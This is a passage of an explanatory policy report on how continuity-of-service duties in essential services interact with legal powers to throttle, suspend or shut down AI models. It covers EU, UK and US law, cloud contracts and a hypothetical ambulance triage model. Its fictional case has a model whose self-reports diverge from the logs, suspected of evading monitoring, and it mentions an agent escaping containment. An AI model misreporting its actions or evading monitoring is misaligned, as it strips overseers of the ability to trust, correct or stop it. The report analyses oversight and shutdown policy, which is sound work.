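# Continuity-of-service obligations and the power to shut down critical AI

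## What does it mean to owe continuous service and keep the power to stop?

A continuity duty is a legal or contractual obligation to keep a service available, or to restore it within a set time after a failure. Such duties are common in essential services, such as power, water, health care and payments, whose interruption would seriously harm society. Many providers of these services now use artificial intelligence for part of their work, often a model that another company develops and hosts. Legislators have begun to write laws and bills that let someone order a dangerous AI system halted. An AI system inside an essential service can fall under both sets of rules, so that one person must keep it running while another has the power to order it shut down.

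### An ambulance service and its model

A hypothetical regional ambulance service covers half a million people from two dispatch centres, with 32 ambulances on the road at busy hours. In each centre, two or three nurses answer calls and one dispatcher assigns the ambulances. When more patients are waiting than there are free ambulances, the service's software sends the nurses' notes over the internet to an AI model, which ranks the patients by urgency. An AI company developed the model and runs it for this service and thousands of other customers in a third company's data centre. One Friday evening, the AI company's engineers notice that the model's reports of its own actions no longer match the logs. They suspect that it is evading their monitoring, but they do not know whether the fault affects the patient rankings.

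The case is fictional, but its dimensions come from *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in two Swedish regions. The researchers' own software, not a vendor's hosted model, marked the waiting patient with the highest risk score, and the staff then decided. With the marking, the first free ambulance went to the patient whose vital signs later proved worst (or tied for worst) in 68.3% of cases, against 62.5% without it. The gain is small and uncertain, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.00 to 1.63, the trial stopped at 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500, and it included only low-priority patients. On those figures, a dispatch centre that lost the tool would make about six fewer good decisions in a hundred, but the loss would be that small only because the staff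 had never stopped sorting patients themselves. There is little other evidence. A review of the field, *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, lists five studies of dispatch support, one of them a randomised trial.

Seattle's fire department has used live prompts from the Danish company Corti since December 2023. GeekWire reported that Corti's AI listens to all of the city's 911 medical calls and prompts dispatchers to route certain patients to a nurse line in Texas instead of sending an ambulance. A statement in The Seattle Times' *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (2026) describes the software as supporting clinical judgement, not replacing it. By November 2026, according to EMS1's *Tech officer* (2026), experts wanted the city to suspend the software until a public evaluation was complete. It is hard to tell how many other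 emergency centres use AI on live calls. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reports that 42% of American 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, but many of those evaluating it may never have used it on a live call.

In the ambulance case, the AI company is the provider, the company that develops an AI system or supplies it to others. The ambulance service is the operator, the organisation that uses the system to deliver a service ("deployer" in the EU AI Act). The case also involves the data-centre company, a regulator and the public. These parties can physically stop very different things.

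The provider has the most precise control. It can refuse requests from one customer or all of them, remove one of the model's functions, or replace the model with an earlier version. The operator can stop sending calls to the model and ignore its rankings, which protects the ambulance service's own patients but leaves the model running for everyone else. The data-centre company can cut power or network connections to the machines, but it may well not know which of them is ranking patients. The regulator cannot physically stop anything and has to order someone else to act. Callers cannot stop the model either, and most will not know that it exists, but they bear the risk of a bad ranking if it stays on and of a slower service if it is shut down.

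In *AI Kill Switches*, a November 2026 briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control over a given means of stopping an AI system, who may not be the technology's developer or owner. Before anyone issues an order, someone therefore has to work out where the incident originates, which measure would end it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to verify the result. Outside office hours, the last two questions may take longer to answer than the stop takes to carry out.

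### Continuity duties and availability percentages

A continuity duty can come from a statute, a licence or a contract. Governments also designate sectors, firms or facilities as critical infrastructure, which usually brings security and resilience duties. Companies usually set continuity duties between themselves through a service-level agreement, a contract term that promises a level of availability and sets the remedy if the supplier misses it.

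Availability is the share of a period during which the service works, so the downtime that a target allows is

(1 − availability) × length of the period.

A year has 8,760 hours. A target of 99.9% therefore allows 0.001 × 8,760 = 8.76 hours of downtime a year, and a target of 99.99% allows a tenth of that, about 53 minutes. Google's *Availability Table* gives the figures for the common targets:

| Availability | Downtime allowed in a year | Downtime allowed in a 30-day month |
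|---|---|---|
| 99% | 3.65 days | 7.2 hours |
| 99.5% | 1.83 days | 3.6 hours |
| 99.9% | 8.76 hours | 43.2 minutes |
| 99.99% | 52.6 minutes | 4.32 minutes |

Hosted AI models are near the top of this table. Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* sets a monthly target of 99.5%, or 95% for some models. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023), which covers Amazon's service for hosted AI models, commits the company to "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach 99.9%. Actual performance can be lower. Anthropic reported that the interface that software uses to access its Claude models was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, which amounts to roughly 20 hours of disruption. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) rates that record as substandard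 for business use.

The percentages also depend on what the parties agree to count. Google Cloud counts downtime only when more than 5% of valid requests fail for at least five minutes in a row, so a complete four-minute outage does not count, though four minutes is a long time for someone waiting for an ambulance. When uptime is measured as a percentage of hours, an outage in a quiet hour before dawn also counts the same as one on a Friday night. For services with uneven demand, Google recommends measuring the share of failed operations instead.

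The remedies for downtime are modest. AWS credits a customer with 10% of the month's charges when availability falls below 99.9%, 25% below 99% and 100% below 95%. Google Cloud caps its credits at half the month's bill. Both providers apply the credit to future use, and it is normally the customer's only remedy, whatever the outage did to the customer's own service. AWS gives no credit for downtime that arises when it suspends a customer's right of use under their agreement. A suspension for safety reasons may fall within that exclusion, depending on the agreement's wording.

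All of these targets suit short breakdowns, but a deliberate stop can last much longer. If the provider in the ambulance case suspends the model for one day, it uses up 2.7 years of the downtime allowed by a 99.9% target, or 27 years of the downtime allowed at 99.99%. Availability for that month drops to 96.7%.

When the model is unavailable, the operator's service fails too if it depends on the model. *The Calculus of Service Availability*, an article on reliability engineering at Google, says that a service is only as available as the sum of its dependencies. Suppose an ambulance service's own software works 99.99% of the time, the model works 99.5% of the time, their failures are independent, and dispatch needs both. Dispatch then works 0.9999 × 0.995 = 99.49% of the time. That is about 45 hours of downtime a year, compared with 53 minutes for the software alone.

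Most of those hours disappear if the service has a fallback, meaning staff, an older system or a second supplier that takes over when the main system stops. The ambulance service might then run in degraded mode, which keeps only the essential functions going. The nurses would rank the patients by hand, more slowly, and ambulances would still leave. A fallback helps only if whatever stopped the main system doesn't stop the fallback too. If the second supplier's product runs on the same model, one fault disables both, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

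### From throttling to shutdown

A "kill switch" can have many settings between normal running and off. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 and which has not become law, lists several. The mildest is throttling, which slows or limits a system without halting it. The provider might cut the computing power behind the model, and the rankings would reach the dispatcher late. It might instead disable one capability, such as running computer code, and a dispatcher who needs only a ranked list might never notice. Suspension is a temporary halt, and it can apply to one account or to everybody. Full shutdown is the most severe measure. The bill also lists moving dependent work to a backup system or to an earlier version of the model, which makes a stop more bearable but isn't itself a degree of stopping.

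Feldgoise and colleagues want officials to look for the least disruptive measure that will halt the incident, because narrower measures do less collateral damage. Choosing a narrow measure, however, requires knowing what has gone wrong. If a malicious customer is misusing the model, blocking the account may be enough. If an AI agent has escaped its contained environment without the company's knowledge, a combination of broader measures may be necessary. The engineers in the ambulance case are closer to the second situation. They could disable one capability and see whether the trouble ends, but they would be relying on the same monitoring they suspect the model of evading. The less they trust that monitoring, the stronger the argument for a broad shutdown, which would also stop the ambulance rankings.

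Stop power, the legal authority to have an AI system restricted, suspended or shut down, is distinct from stop capability, the technical means of doing so. A provider, operator, regulator or court may hold stop power. The American bill treats the two separately. One subsection would require large AI companies to maintain the means to stop their models. In writing that rule, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Another subsection would let the Secretary order a stop after certain serious incidents.

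A party can have the authority to shut down an AI system without the ability to do so, or the ability without the authority. PauseAI UK (2026), a group that campaigns for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI, criticised Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in evidence to Parliament in January 2026. The group said the bill would let a minister direct a firm to disable equipment on national-security grounds, but would not require the firm to have a working means of disabling an AI system. The firm might therefore be unable to carry out the order. The data-centre company, by contrast, can cut the power at any moment but may have no right to do so. A firm may also be unable to limit a shutdown to the users an order covers. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two newest models. According to Small Wars Journal's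 *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the company could not check nationality at scale, and the result was a de facto global shutdown.

### How the duties conflict

People who say that continuity duties "conflict" with stopping a dangerous system may mean any of three things, and the remedies differ.

Two duties contradict each other when obeying one breaches the other. Suppose the provider's contract with the ambulance service requires it to keep the model available, with no exception for official orders, and a regulator orders it to shut the model down within the hour. The provider will breach one of these duties whatever it does, unless another rule ranks one above the other.

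In a penalty conflict, stopping is lawful but carries a penalty. The provider may be entitled to suspend the model and still owe credits to thousands of customers. The ambulance service may be free to switch the model off at any time but then miss its response times. The penalty need not be a fine. PauseAI UK describes an operator with no fallback, who has a reason to keep a compromised system running because switching it off would cause an immediate and visible blackout, while the harm from leaving it on may never come. The reasoning is plausible, but the group presents it as a threat model, not as a record of what operators have done.

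Legal uncertainty deters the provider from suspending the model. On a Friday evening, its lawyers cannot say whether a suspension on suspicion alone would breach the contract, or whether a regulator would later call it reckless towards patients. The model keeps ranking patients while the provider waits for a clearer answer. A legislature can reduce this uncertainty with a safe harbour, a rule that protects someone from liability if they act under stated conditions, but vague conditions would leave the provider unsure again.

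One way to distinguish deterrence, a penalty and a contradiction is to imagine that everyone involved had instant, perfect legal advice. Deterrence would vanish, the penalty would remain but its exact size would be known, and a contradiction would be obvious.

It also matters whether a continuity duty attaches to a service or to a particular system that provides it. The ambulance service owes the public an answer to emergency calls and an ambulance for those who need one, and it could meet that duty with an AI model, a printed protocol or an experienced nurse. Google Cloud's promise of 99.5% attaches to a particular system, specifically to two named functions of one programming interface. PauseAI UK drafted its amendment to the British bill with this difference in mind. Operators would first identify which functions are essential, and then maintain the ability to run them in degraded mode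 with the AI system unavailable or isolated. Everyday contracts are often less precise. A clause under which "the triage system shall be available 99.9% of the time" could refer to the sorting of patients or to the software that currently does it, and the parties may never have considered which.

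## Who is obliged to keep AI services running?

Most continuity duties in force bind the operator of an essential service, which in the ambulance case is the ambulance service. EU law also binds the data centres that house AI models, and a British bill would do the same. A model's developer owes much less under statute, and most of its obligations come from its contracts. None of the laws in the table requires an AI model to be available for a set percentage of the time.

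| Law | Status in early December 2026 | AI provider | Data centre | Operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2 Directive (EU) | In force | Only if it falls in a listed category, such as cloud computing | Yes | Yes, in listed sectors |
| Critical Entities Resilience Directive (EU) | In force, with duties starting ten months after notification | No | No | Yes, once a government has identified it as critical |
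| AI Act, Article 15 (EU) | Applies to most listed high-risk uses from 2 December 2027 | Yes, for high-risk systems | No | No |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Not yet law | Only through designation as a critical supplier | Yes, above a size threshold | Already under 2018 regulations |
| Critical infrastructure designation (US) | In force for 16 sectors, AI not among them | No uptime duty | No uptime duty | No uptime duty |

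### European Union

Several EU laws can apply to the same AI system. The law firm Mishcon de Reya lists five in *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), including NIS2 and the AI Act, and notes that whether each applies depends on what an AI agent does, where it operates and who uses it.

NIS2, the EU's second directive on network and information security, contains the broadest continuity duty. Member states have had to apply it since 18 October 2024. Article 21 requires organisations in listed sectors, including energy, health care, drinking water, cloud computing and data centres, to manage the risks to the computer systems they rely on. Their measures must include "business continuity, such as backup management and disaster recovery". The directive mostly exempts small firms.

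AI developers are not on the list, but a company that offers a model over the internet may still count as a cloud computing provider. The directive defines such a provider as one that gives customers remote access to a flexible pool of shared computing resources. A hosted model fits that description fairly well, since thousands of customers share the same machines and draw on them as needed. But those customers buy answers from a model and do not administer any computers. A provider that runs its model on another company's cloud has a better argument for falling outside the definition than one that also sells the computing.

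Article 21 imposes a duty to prepare, so a cloud company that suspends a dangerous model does not breach it merely because the model is off, provided the company had taken proportionate measures for such a loss. But it may have to report the stop. In 2024 the European Commission adopted rules for cloud and data-centre companies that treat a complete cloud service outage of more than 30 minutes as a significant incident. The rules exempt scheduled interruptions, but an emergency halt is not scheduled. The provider in the ambulance case, if it counts as a cloud company, would probably have to send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, even though the stop had worked as intended.

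The Critical Entities Resilience Directive covers hazards other than cyberattacks, such as floods, sabotage and the loss of a supplier. Governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify the critical entities in eleven sectors. Each entity's duties start ten months after its government notifies it, so those of an operator notified in the summer of 2026 start around the middle of 2027. Article 13 requires the operator to take measures to prevent incidents, limit their consequences and recover from them. In planning its recovery, it must consider "business continuity measures and the identification of alternative supply chains".

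That phrase is the closest general EU law comes to requiring a fallback for an AI supplier. A water company that relied on one hosted model to run its pumps would have to consider what else could do the job. It would not necessarily have to buy a second system, because the duty is to take proportionate measures, and having staff who can run the pumps by hand might be enough. The directive leaves digital infrastructure and finance to other laws, so a data centre has no duties under Article 13 even if its government identifies it as critical. Banks have their own regulation, DORA, which has related rules on leaving a supplier and on depending too heavily on one.

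Article 15 of the AI Act directly requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, whether they arise inside the system or in its surroundings. The article mentions "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans", but the word "may" leaves the choice of method to the provider. The duty covers how well the system copes with faults while it is running, so a provider that withdraws a robust system from every customer does not breach it. A fail-safe plan may well be an orderly shutdown. The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models, which apply to the large models that many products are built on, contain no availability duty either.

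The EU has also delayed these obligations for the listed high-risk uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but a public authority that uses such a system must comply by 2 August 2030.

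Few of the AI systems in critical infrastructure will count as high-risk. As McCann FitzGerald explain, three conditions must all hold under the draft guidelines:

- The system is intended as a safety component, which means that it directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure.
- It helps to run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or a supply of electricity, gas, heating or water.
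- A government has designated the operator as a critical entity under the resilience directive.

An AI system that detects anomalies in a grid's load distribution meets the first condition, but one that forecasts demand to make the grid more efficient does not if other equipment handles safety. Losing either system could make a grid company's work harder, so the category doesn't reflect how much an operator depends on a system.

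The third condition means that the same product can be high-risk at one water company and unregulated at its neighbour. The operator does not have to tell the provider about its own designation, and may instead require high-risk compliance in its procurement documents. A provider could therefore learn of its duty to build a robust system from a tender rather than from the authorities.

The ambulance service's model would be high-risk whether or not it met the three conditions for infrastructure, because the Act's list of high-risk uses separately includes systems that set priorities in dispatching emergency services. If the service is a public authority and started using the model before December 2027, the provider would have until August 2030 to make it comply with the Act.

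### United Kingdom

In September 2024 the British government designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, alongside energy and water. The designation gave the industry a dedicated team of officials, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre and help coordinating emergency responses, but it did not oblige any data centre to stay open.

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring data centres under regulations from 2018, which already require operators of essential services to prevent incidents and reduce their impact, "with a view to ensuring the continuity of those services". At the bill's second reading in the House of Lords, the government said it would regulate data centres above the bill's thresholds as essential services, according to Westminster Brief. In the bill as introduced, the threshold was one megawatt of rated IT load, the electrical power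 that a site can supply to its computing equipment, or ten megawatts for a data centre that serves only its owner. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, tabled an amendment to let the communications regulator, Ofcom, bring in smaller sites whose failure would seriously affect the economy or daily life, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

The incident rules would require a data centre to send a first notification within 24 hours of becoming aware of a serious incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. After the full report, it would have to identify the customers likely to have been harmed and tell them what had happened, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). This notice helps customers limit further damage, but it comes late for anyone who needs to start a fallback. If a fault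 at the data centre stopped the ambulance service's model on a Friday evening, the full report would be due by Monday evening, and the customer notice could come after that. The ambulance service would need a faster warning under its contract, or its own way of noticing that the rankings had stopped.

The data centre's duty would also cover only its own systems. If the provider suspends the model while the servers keep running, the data centre has had no incident.

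Parliament has therefore argued about whether to regulate the AI companies as well. In the Commons committee on 5 February 2026, the minister resisted amendments on reporting AI incidents. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15*, the minister called the bill "technology-agnostic" and said that naming AI would place undue priority on one source of risk. The minister added that the government was dealing with AI risks mainly at the point of use, and through bodies such as the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models.

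This argument has some merit, but it works better for operators than for suppliers. A hospital has the same duty to its patients whether a model, a database or a power cable fails, and a law that lists technologies soon goes out of date. The hospital can prepare for the loss of a model, but it may be unable to influence whether the model's developer keeps it running, warns of a fault or withdraws it overnight.

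Another of Kidron's amendments, in UK Parliament's list of 14 August 2026, would have added "an AI product or service" to the definition of a relevant digital service. Its purpose was to probe whether the definition already covered large language models and chatbots. The Lords committee sat on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). The government declined that month to bring AI vendors into the bill.

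The government then shifted its position. On 12 October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the Commons that the government was considering how the bill could better protect against AI cyber risks and loss of control (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). Narayan's examples were reporting near misses, reducing AI-driven risk across organisations and studying AI incidents so that others could learn from them. A week later the government tabled an amendment. It would help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow.

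Smith (2026) reads the new clause more broadly. In *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion piece for UnHerd, Smith argues that if an energy company or data centre used an AI model, both the model and its developer could count as a critical supplier under the bill. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require it to test its models and punish it for refusing. Smith objects that Parliament had almost no time to examine this power, and that Britain depends on foreign models whose makers already hold some back. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI that found companies had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States.

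Even on Smith's reading, the clause covers inspection and testing, so a developer could comply fully and still withdraw its model the next day. Designation as a critical supplier might not prevent this. PauseAI UK complained in January that the bill would let regulators designate critical suppliers without imposing any baseline duties on them. What those suppliers had to do would depend on later regulations.

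The bill has not yet become law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take up the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter. Eight days before the Commons debate, the Lords' National Resilience Committee warned that the bill fell short of the security standards the country needed and urged ministers to widen its scope, as Martin (2026) reported in *British government ‘complacent’ on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*.

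### United States

A 2001 US statute defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets so vital that their incapacity or destruction would have a debilitating impact on national security, the economy, or public health or safety. The federal government currently recognises 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and AI is not one of them.

Designating a sector as critical infrastructure mostly brings help to the companies in it. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* lists benefits that include incident response, cybersecurity software and tailored threat intelligence, often free of charge, as well as higher priority for federal attention. Each sector also has a lead agency. Designation does not require companies in the 16 sectors to promise any level of availability. When American operators must provide continuous service, the duty comes from the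 laws of their own industry, such as the reliability standards for the power grid.

In August 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that campaigns for AI regulation, called on the president to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector. Its report, *The Invisible Backbone*, applies four tests from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads federal work to protect critical infrastructure. A sector must be a coherent group of assets with common functions, its disruption must be debilitating, existing rules must fail to manage its risks, and designation must bring a real benefit.

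The group's case is weakest on the second test. Much of its evidence concerns how many people use AI. For example, 64% of federal employees use it at least several times a week, and 51% of professional software developers use it daily. Those figures do not show what would happen if the tools stopped. A programmer who loses an AI assistant may just work more slowly, which is annoying and expensive but not debilitating. The group's evidence on concentration is better. Many products rely on a handful of models, so a flaw in one can spread to everything built on it, and an outage could affect many sectors at once. The report also describes physical vulnerabilities. Most AI data centres have only short-term backup power, and Iran attacked Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026.

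There are also doubts about the first and third tests. The proposed sector would include model developers, data centres, chip factories and the platforms that deliver AI to customers, many of which arguably belong to existing sectors. Matt Hayden, a former assistant secretary of homeland security, told CyberScoop that frontier models would probably become critical infrastructure one day, but perhaps within the information technology or telecommunications sectors. He also expected agencies to fight over which of them would lead.

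In 2024, the government decided against making space systems a separate sector. Officials explained that space was already so ingrained in many sectors that a separate one made no sense. Americans for Responsible Innovation replies that space already had regulators, while AI has no comparable authority. That answers a point about regulation but not the officials' point about overlap, which applies to AI at least as well, especially since the group stresses in its report how deeply AI is embedded in other industries.

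A programme called ANCHOR-CI may offer a quicker route. According to Hayden, the Department of Homeland Security introduced it in July 2026, and it lets the director of CISA add individual companies to existing sectors. Bob Kolasky, who used to run CISA's National Risk Management Center, expects companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to receive the designation eventually but is unsure whether the programme will improve on what came before.

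The proposed designation would require AI companies to report cyber incidents and give the lead agency the power to develop security and resilience standards. The report also recommends enforceable standards for data centres. These measures mainly defend against attackers. The report does not propose that companies guarantee uptime, and it does not cover a provider switching off its own model because the model has become dangerous.

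Designation could still make such a stop harder to order. The AI Kill Switch Act would require the Secretary of Homeland Security to weigh disruption to critical infrastructure when writing rules under the Act. At present, the Secretary would have to ask which hospitals or power companies rely on a model. If AI were itself a critical sector, halting any major model would almost by definition disrupt critical infrastructure, whatever the model was used for. The Secretary could still decide that the danger outweighed the disruption, but a company opposing the stop could cite an official finding in its favor.

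### Availability promises and suspension clauses

Without a statutory duty, an operator has to rely on its contract with the provider. Unlike Google Cloud and AWS, Anthropic set no availability target in its standard commercial terms in 2025, so a customer who wanted one had to pay for a higher tier of service or negotiate.

The three companies also reserve the right to suspend a customer, and their clauses differ in ways that matter for safety. These are the main grounds in their standard terms, in the versions current in 2025:

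| | Grounds for immediate suspension | Notice and remedy |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | The customer's use poses a security risk, could harm AWS's systems or other customers, or could expose AWS or others to liability; breach of the agreement | Suspension takes effect on notice; no service credits for the period |
| Google Cloud | The customer's use could harm the service or other customers; suspected unauthorised access; a legal requirement | On request, Google gives the reason as soon as reasonably possible, unless the law forbids it |
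| Anthropic | A risk to the services or an attack on them; certain breaches by the customer; a legal prohibition; loss of a supplier that Anthropic needs | Reasonable efforts to give written notice; no liability for the customer's losses |

Most of the grounds for suspension at AWS and Google Cloud concern something the customer has done. The ambulance service, however, sent the nurses' notes to the model as agreed, and the fault lies in the model. A provider with AWS's wording might argue that continued use could expose someone to liability, since a bad ranking could injure a patient, but this would stretch a clause that seems intended for fraud and hacking. A provider with Google Cloud's wording would have a stronger case once an official had ordered a stop, because that wording allows suspension whenever the provider reasonably believes the law requires it. If the provider had only the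 engineers' suspicion, it would be in much the same position as under AWS's wording.

Of the three clauses, Anthropic's comes closest to covering a model that evades monitoring, because it mentions a risk to the services. But it mentions an attack alongside that risk, which suggests that the drafters were thinking of outsiders. None of the clauses plainly covers a provider that loses confidence in its own model.

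Besides suspending a customer, a provider can take a model away by changing or discontinuing the service. AWS normally gives at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues an important function, but it need not do so if keeping to the notice period would pose a security problem or break the law. This exception depends on the service rather than the customer's behaviour, so it may suit a dangerous model better than the suspension clause does. But it was written for retiring a product and provides little guidance on when the service should be restored.

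An operator may also depend on two companies that can each suspend its AI service. If the ambulance service buys access to a model through a cloud platform, the platform can close the account, and the model's developer may be able to withdraw the model from the platform. A promise from one company to keep the AI service running does not bind the other.

### Customers who want to prevent a switch-off

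Some large customers want more than credits. In 2025, European governments worried that Washington might order American technology companies to cut them off, and in April Microsoft responded with a set of commitments. It promised to promptly contest any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, going to court if necessary, and said it would write this promise into its contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. It also promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to arrange for European partners to keep operations going if it lost in court.

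Microsoft promised only to fight an order, so if the courts upheld it, the company would have to comply, and continuity would then depend on the European partners. The commitment applies to orders from governments, so Microsoft could still suspend a service on its own initiative if the service became unsafe. But the commitment might delay a shutdown ordered by a regulator. Microsoft could be contractually bound to oppose an order to halt a dangerous AI system on its European cloud, unless the contract made an exception for safety.

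The US government has gone further as a customer. Since 2018, a standard clause of the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has barred suppliers of commercial software from unilaterally suspending the government's rights. A supplier that believes an agency has broken the agreement must pursue a legal claim and keep performing in the meantime. The clause is much less suitable for a dangerous model than for a dispute about licence fees, where a delay costs money and a court can provide a remedy later, because the supplier may have to leave the danger in place until the dispute is resolved.

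In April 2025, the White House budget office issued guidance on buying AI that told agencies to protect themselves against dependence on a single vendor, for instance by securing the right to move their data and models elsewhere. This also helps with continuity, because an agency that can switch vendors has less need to require its current one to keep providing the service.

The military has been more demanding. In a January 2026 memorandum quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed the department to adopt AI quickly because "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The department also wanted its contracts to permit any lawful use of a model. Anthropic refused to give up two restrictions on how the military could use Claude, and the department declared the company a risk to its supply chain.

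In the lawsuit that followed, the government argued that Anthropic might disable its model or change its behaviour during a military operation if the company thought its restrictions were being ignored. Anthropic replied that it could do neither, because once the model was running on the military's systems, the company's staff could not switch it off remotely or update it without the government's approval.

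The two sides were arguing about whether Anthropic could stop the model, whatever the contract allowed. The government's fear is reasonable for any customer whose model runs on the vendor's servers, because the vendor can stop it at will, and a clause forbidding this only lets the customer sue for breach afterwards. Moving the model onto the customer's systems removes that risk much more reliably than a contract can, but it also removes a safeguard. If Anthropic's engineers discovered that a model on those systems was evading its monitoring, they could warn the department but, by the company's own account, could not shut the model down.

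## Who can require an AI service to stop?

Few laws let an official order an AI service to stop, and those that do rarely require the official to consider how that would affect people who depend on it. The clearest wording on that point is in a California bill that the governor vetoed and in a section of a Montana bill that legislators rewrote before passing it. The US AI Kill Switch Act would require the government to consider disruption when it writes general rules, but not when it orders a particular company to shut down a model.

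| Law | Who decides on a stop | Trigger | Who must stop | Must they weigh the disruption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 26(5) (EU, from December 2027 for most listed uses) | The operator | Reason to think that normal use may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | The operator | No |
| AI Act, Article 79 (EU) | A national market surveillance authority | The system presents such a risk and breaches the Act | The provider or another company in the supply chain | Only under the general principle of proportionality |
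| AI Act, Article 93 (EU) | The European Commission | A stop is "necessary and appropriate" | The provider of a general-purpose model | Only under the general principle of proportionality |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US, bill) | The Secretary of Homeland Security | A "covered incident" has occurred | A large AI company | Only when writing rules |
| Clause 43 (UK, bill) | The Secretary of State | A compromise of a firm's systems, or the threat of one, endangers national security | A regulated firm | Only as part of proportionality |
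| New clause 12 (UK, not adopted) | The Secretary of State | An AI emergency poses a catastrophic risk | A data centre | No |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | The developer | Conditions that the developer sets in advance | The developer | Yes, "as appropriate" |
| Right to Compute Act (Montana, as introduced in 2025) | The operator | None specified | The operator | Yes, but the enacted version has no stop |
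| Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization (South Korea, in force) | The head of a central government agency | Urgent danger to someone's life or body | A developer, user or service provider | No, but the recipient may refuse for a good reason |

### Stop buttons and recalls under the EU AI Act

Article 14(4)(e) of the AI Act gives the operator's staff the power to stop a high-risk system. The provider must supply the system so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" and bring it to a halt in a safe state. The safe state depends on the task. Software that controls a water company's pumps might hold the pressure steady until an engineer takes over, since cutting every pump at once can burst pipes. The ambulance service's model might clear its last ranking from the dispatcher's screen so that nobody follows an outdated list.

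The article covers only the state of the system, so a triage model that stops cleanly has probably met the requirement even if the service is left with two nurses and forty unsorted calls. The provider has to enable a stop only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for argument about systems that are hard to interrupt. The button works only for the operator that presses it, and the model continues to serve everyone else.

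Article 26 requires operators to give their human overseers the necessary authority, which adds a stop power to the stop capability that a button provides. Under paragraph 5, an operator must suspend use of a system if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the provider and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces product rules.

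Under EU product law, something is a risk only if it goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose, so ordinary errors do not trigger the duty. The Swedish dispatch software sent the first ambulance to the sickest patient in about two-thirds of cases. Its misses would probably not justify suspending it, though a sudden drop in that rate might.

Article 26(5) makes no exception for essential services. An ambulance service with a fallback can usually suspend its AI system as the article requires and still meet its continuity duty, because that duty is to provide ambulances, with or without a computer ranking. An operator without a fallback may have to breach one duty to meet the other, and the article does not settle which comes first. It also sets no conditions for switching the system back on.

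The operator may not know that anything is wrong. In the ambulance case, only the provider's engineers have seen the mismatched logs. If a provider has reason to think its high-risk system breaches the Act, Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system immediately, and to tell operators. But the engineers don't know whether the fault affects the rankings, so the provider's lawyers could argue either way about whether the provider has reason to think there is a breach. For most of the listed high-risk uses, none of these duties applies before 2 December 2027.

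National authorities have their own powers under Article 79, but these suit a defective product better than an emergency. The authority must first evaluate the system and, unless the matter is urgent, give the company at least ten working days to respond before it acts. If it finds both a risk and a breach of the Act, it orders the company to fix, withdraw or recall the system and gives it at most 15 working days to do so. If the company does too little, the authority can restrict or prohibit the system in its own country.

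Withdrawing a system here means keeping it from reaching further customers, while a recall also covers disabling it for those who already have it. This distinction is clear for a physical machine but less clear for a hosted model, because the provider supplies the model anew with every request. An authority that wanted to stop the ambulance rankings would therefore be wise to order a recall.

The European Commission supervises general-purpose models and, under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall one where this is "necessary and appropriate". Although this is formally a request, a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026. Of all the powers in force to stop an AI service, this one could affect the largest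 number of essential services at once, because hospital software, bank software and the ambulance rankings may all depend on a single model.

None of these articles requires the authority to find out who depends on the system. EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, and a provider could argue in court that a recall would do more harm than the fault. But the EU's market surveillance regulation ties proportionality to the harm from the company's breach and does not mention harm from the remedy. An authority could reasonably consider both kinds of harm, but it could also order a recall without asking any hospital how it would be affected.

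### The AI Kill Switch Act

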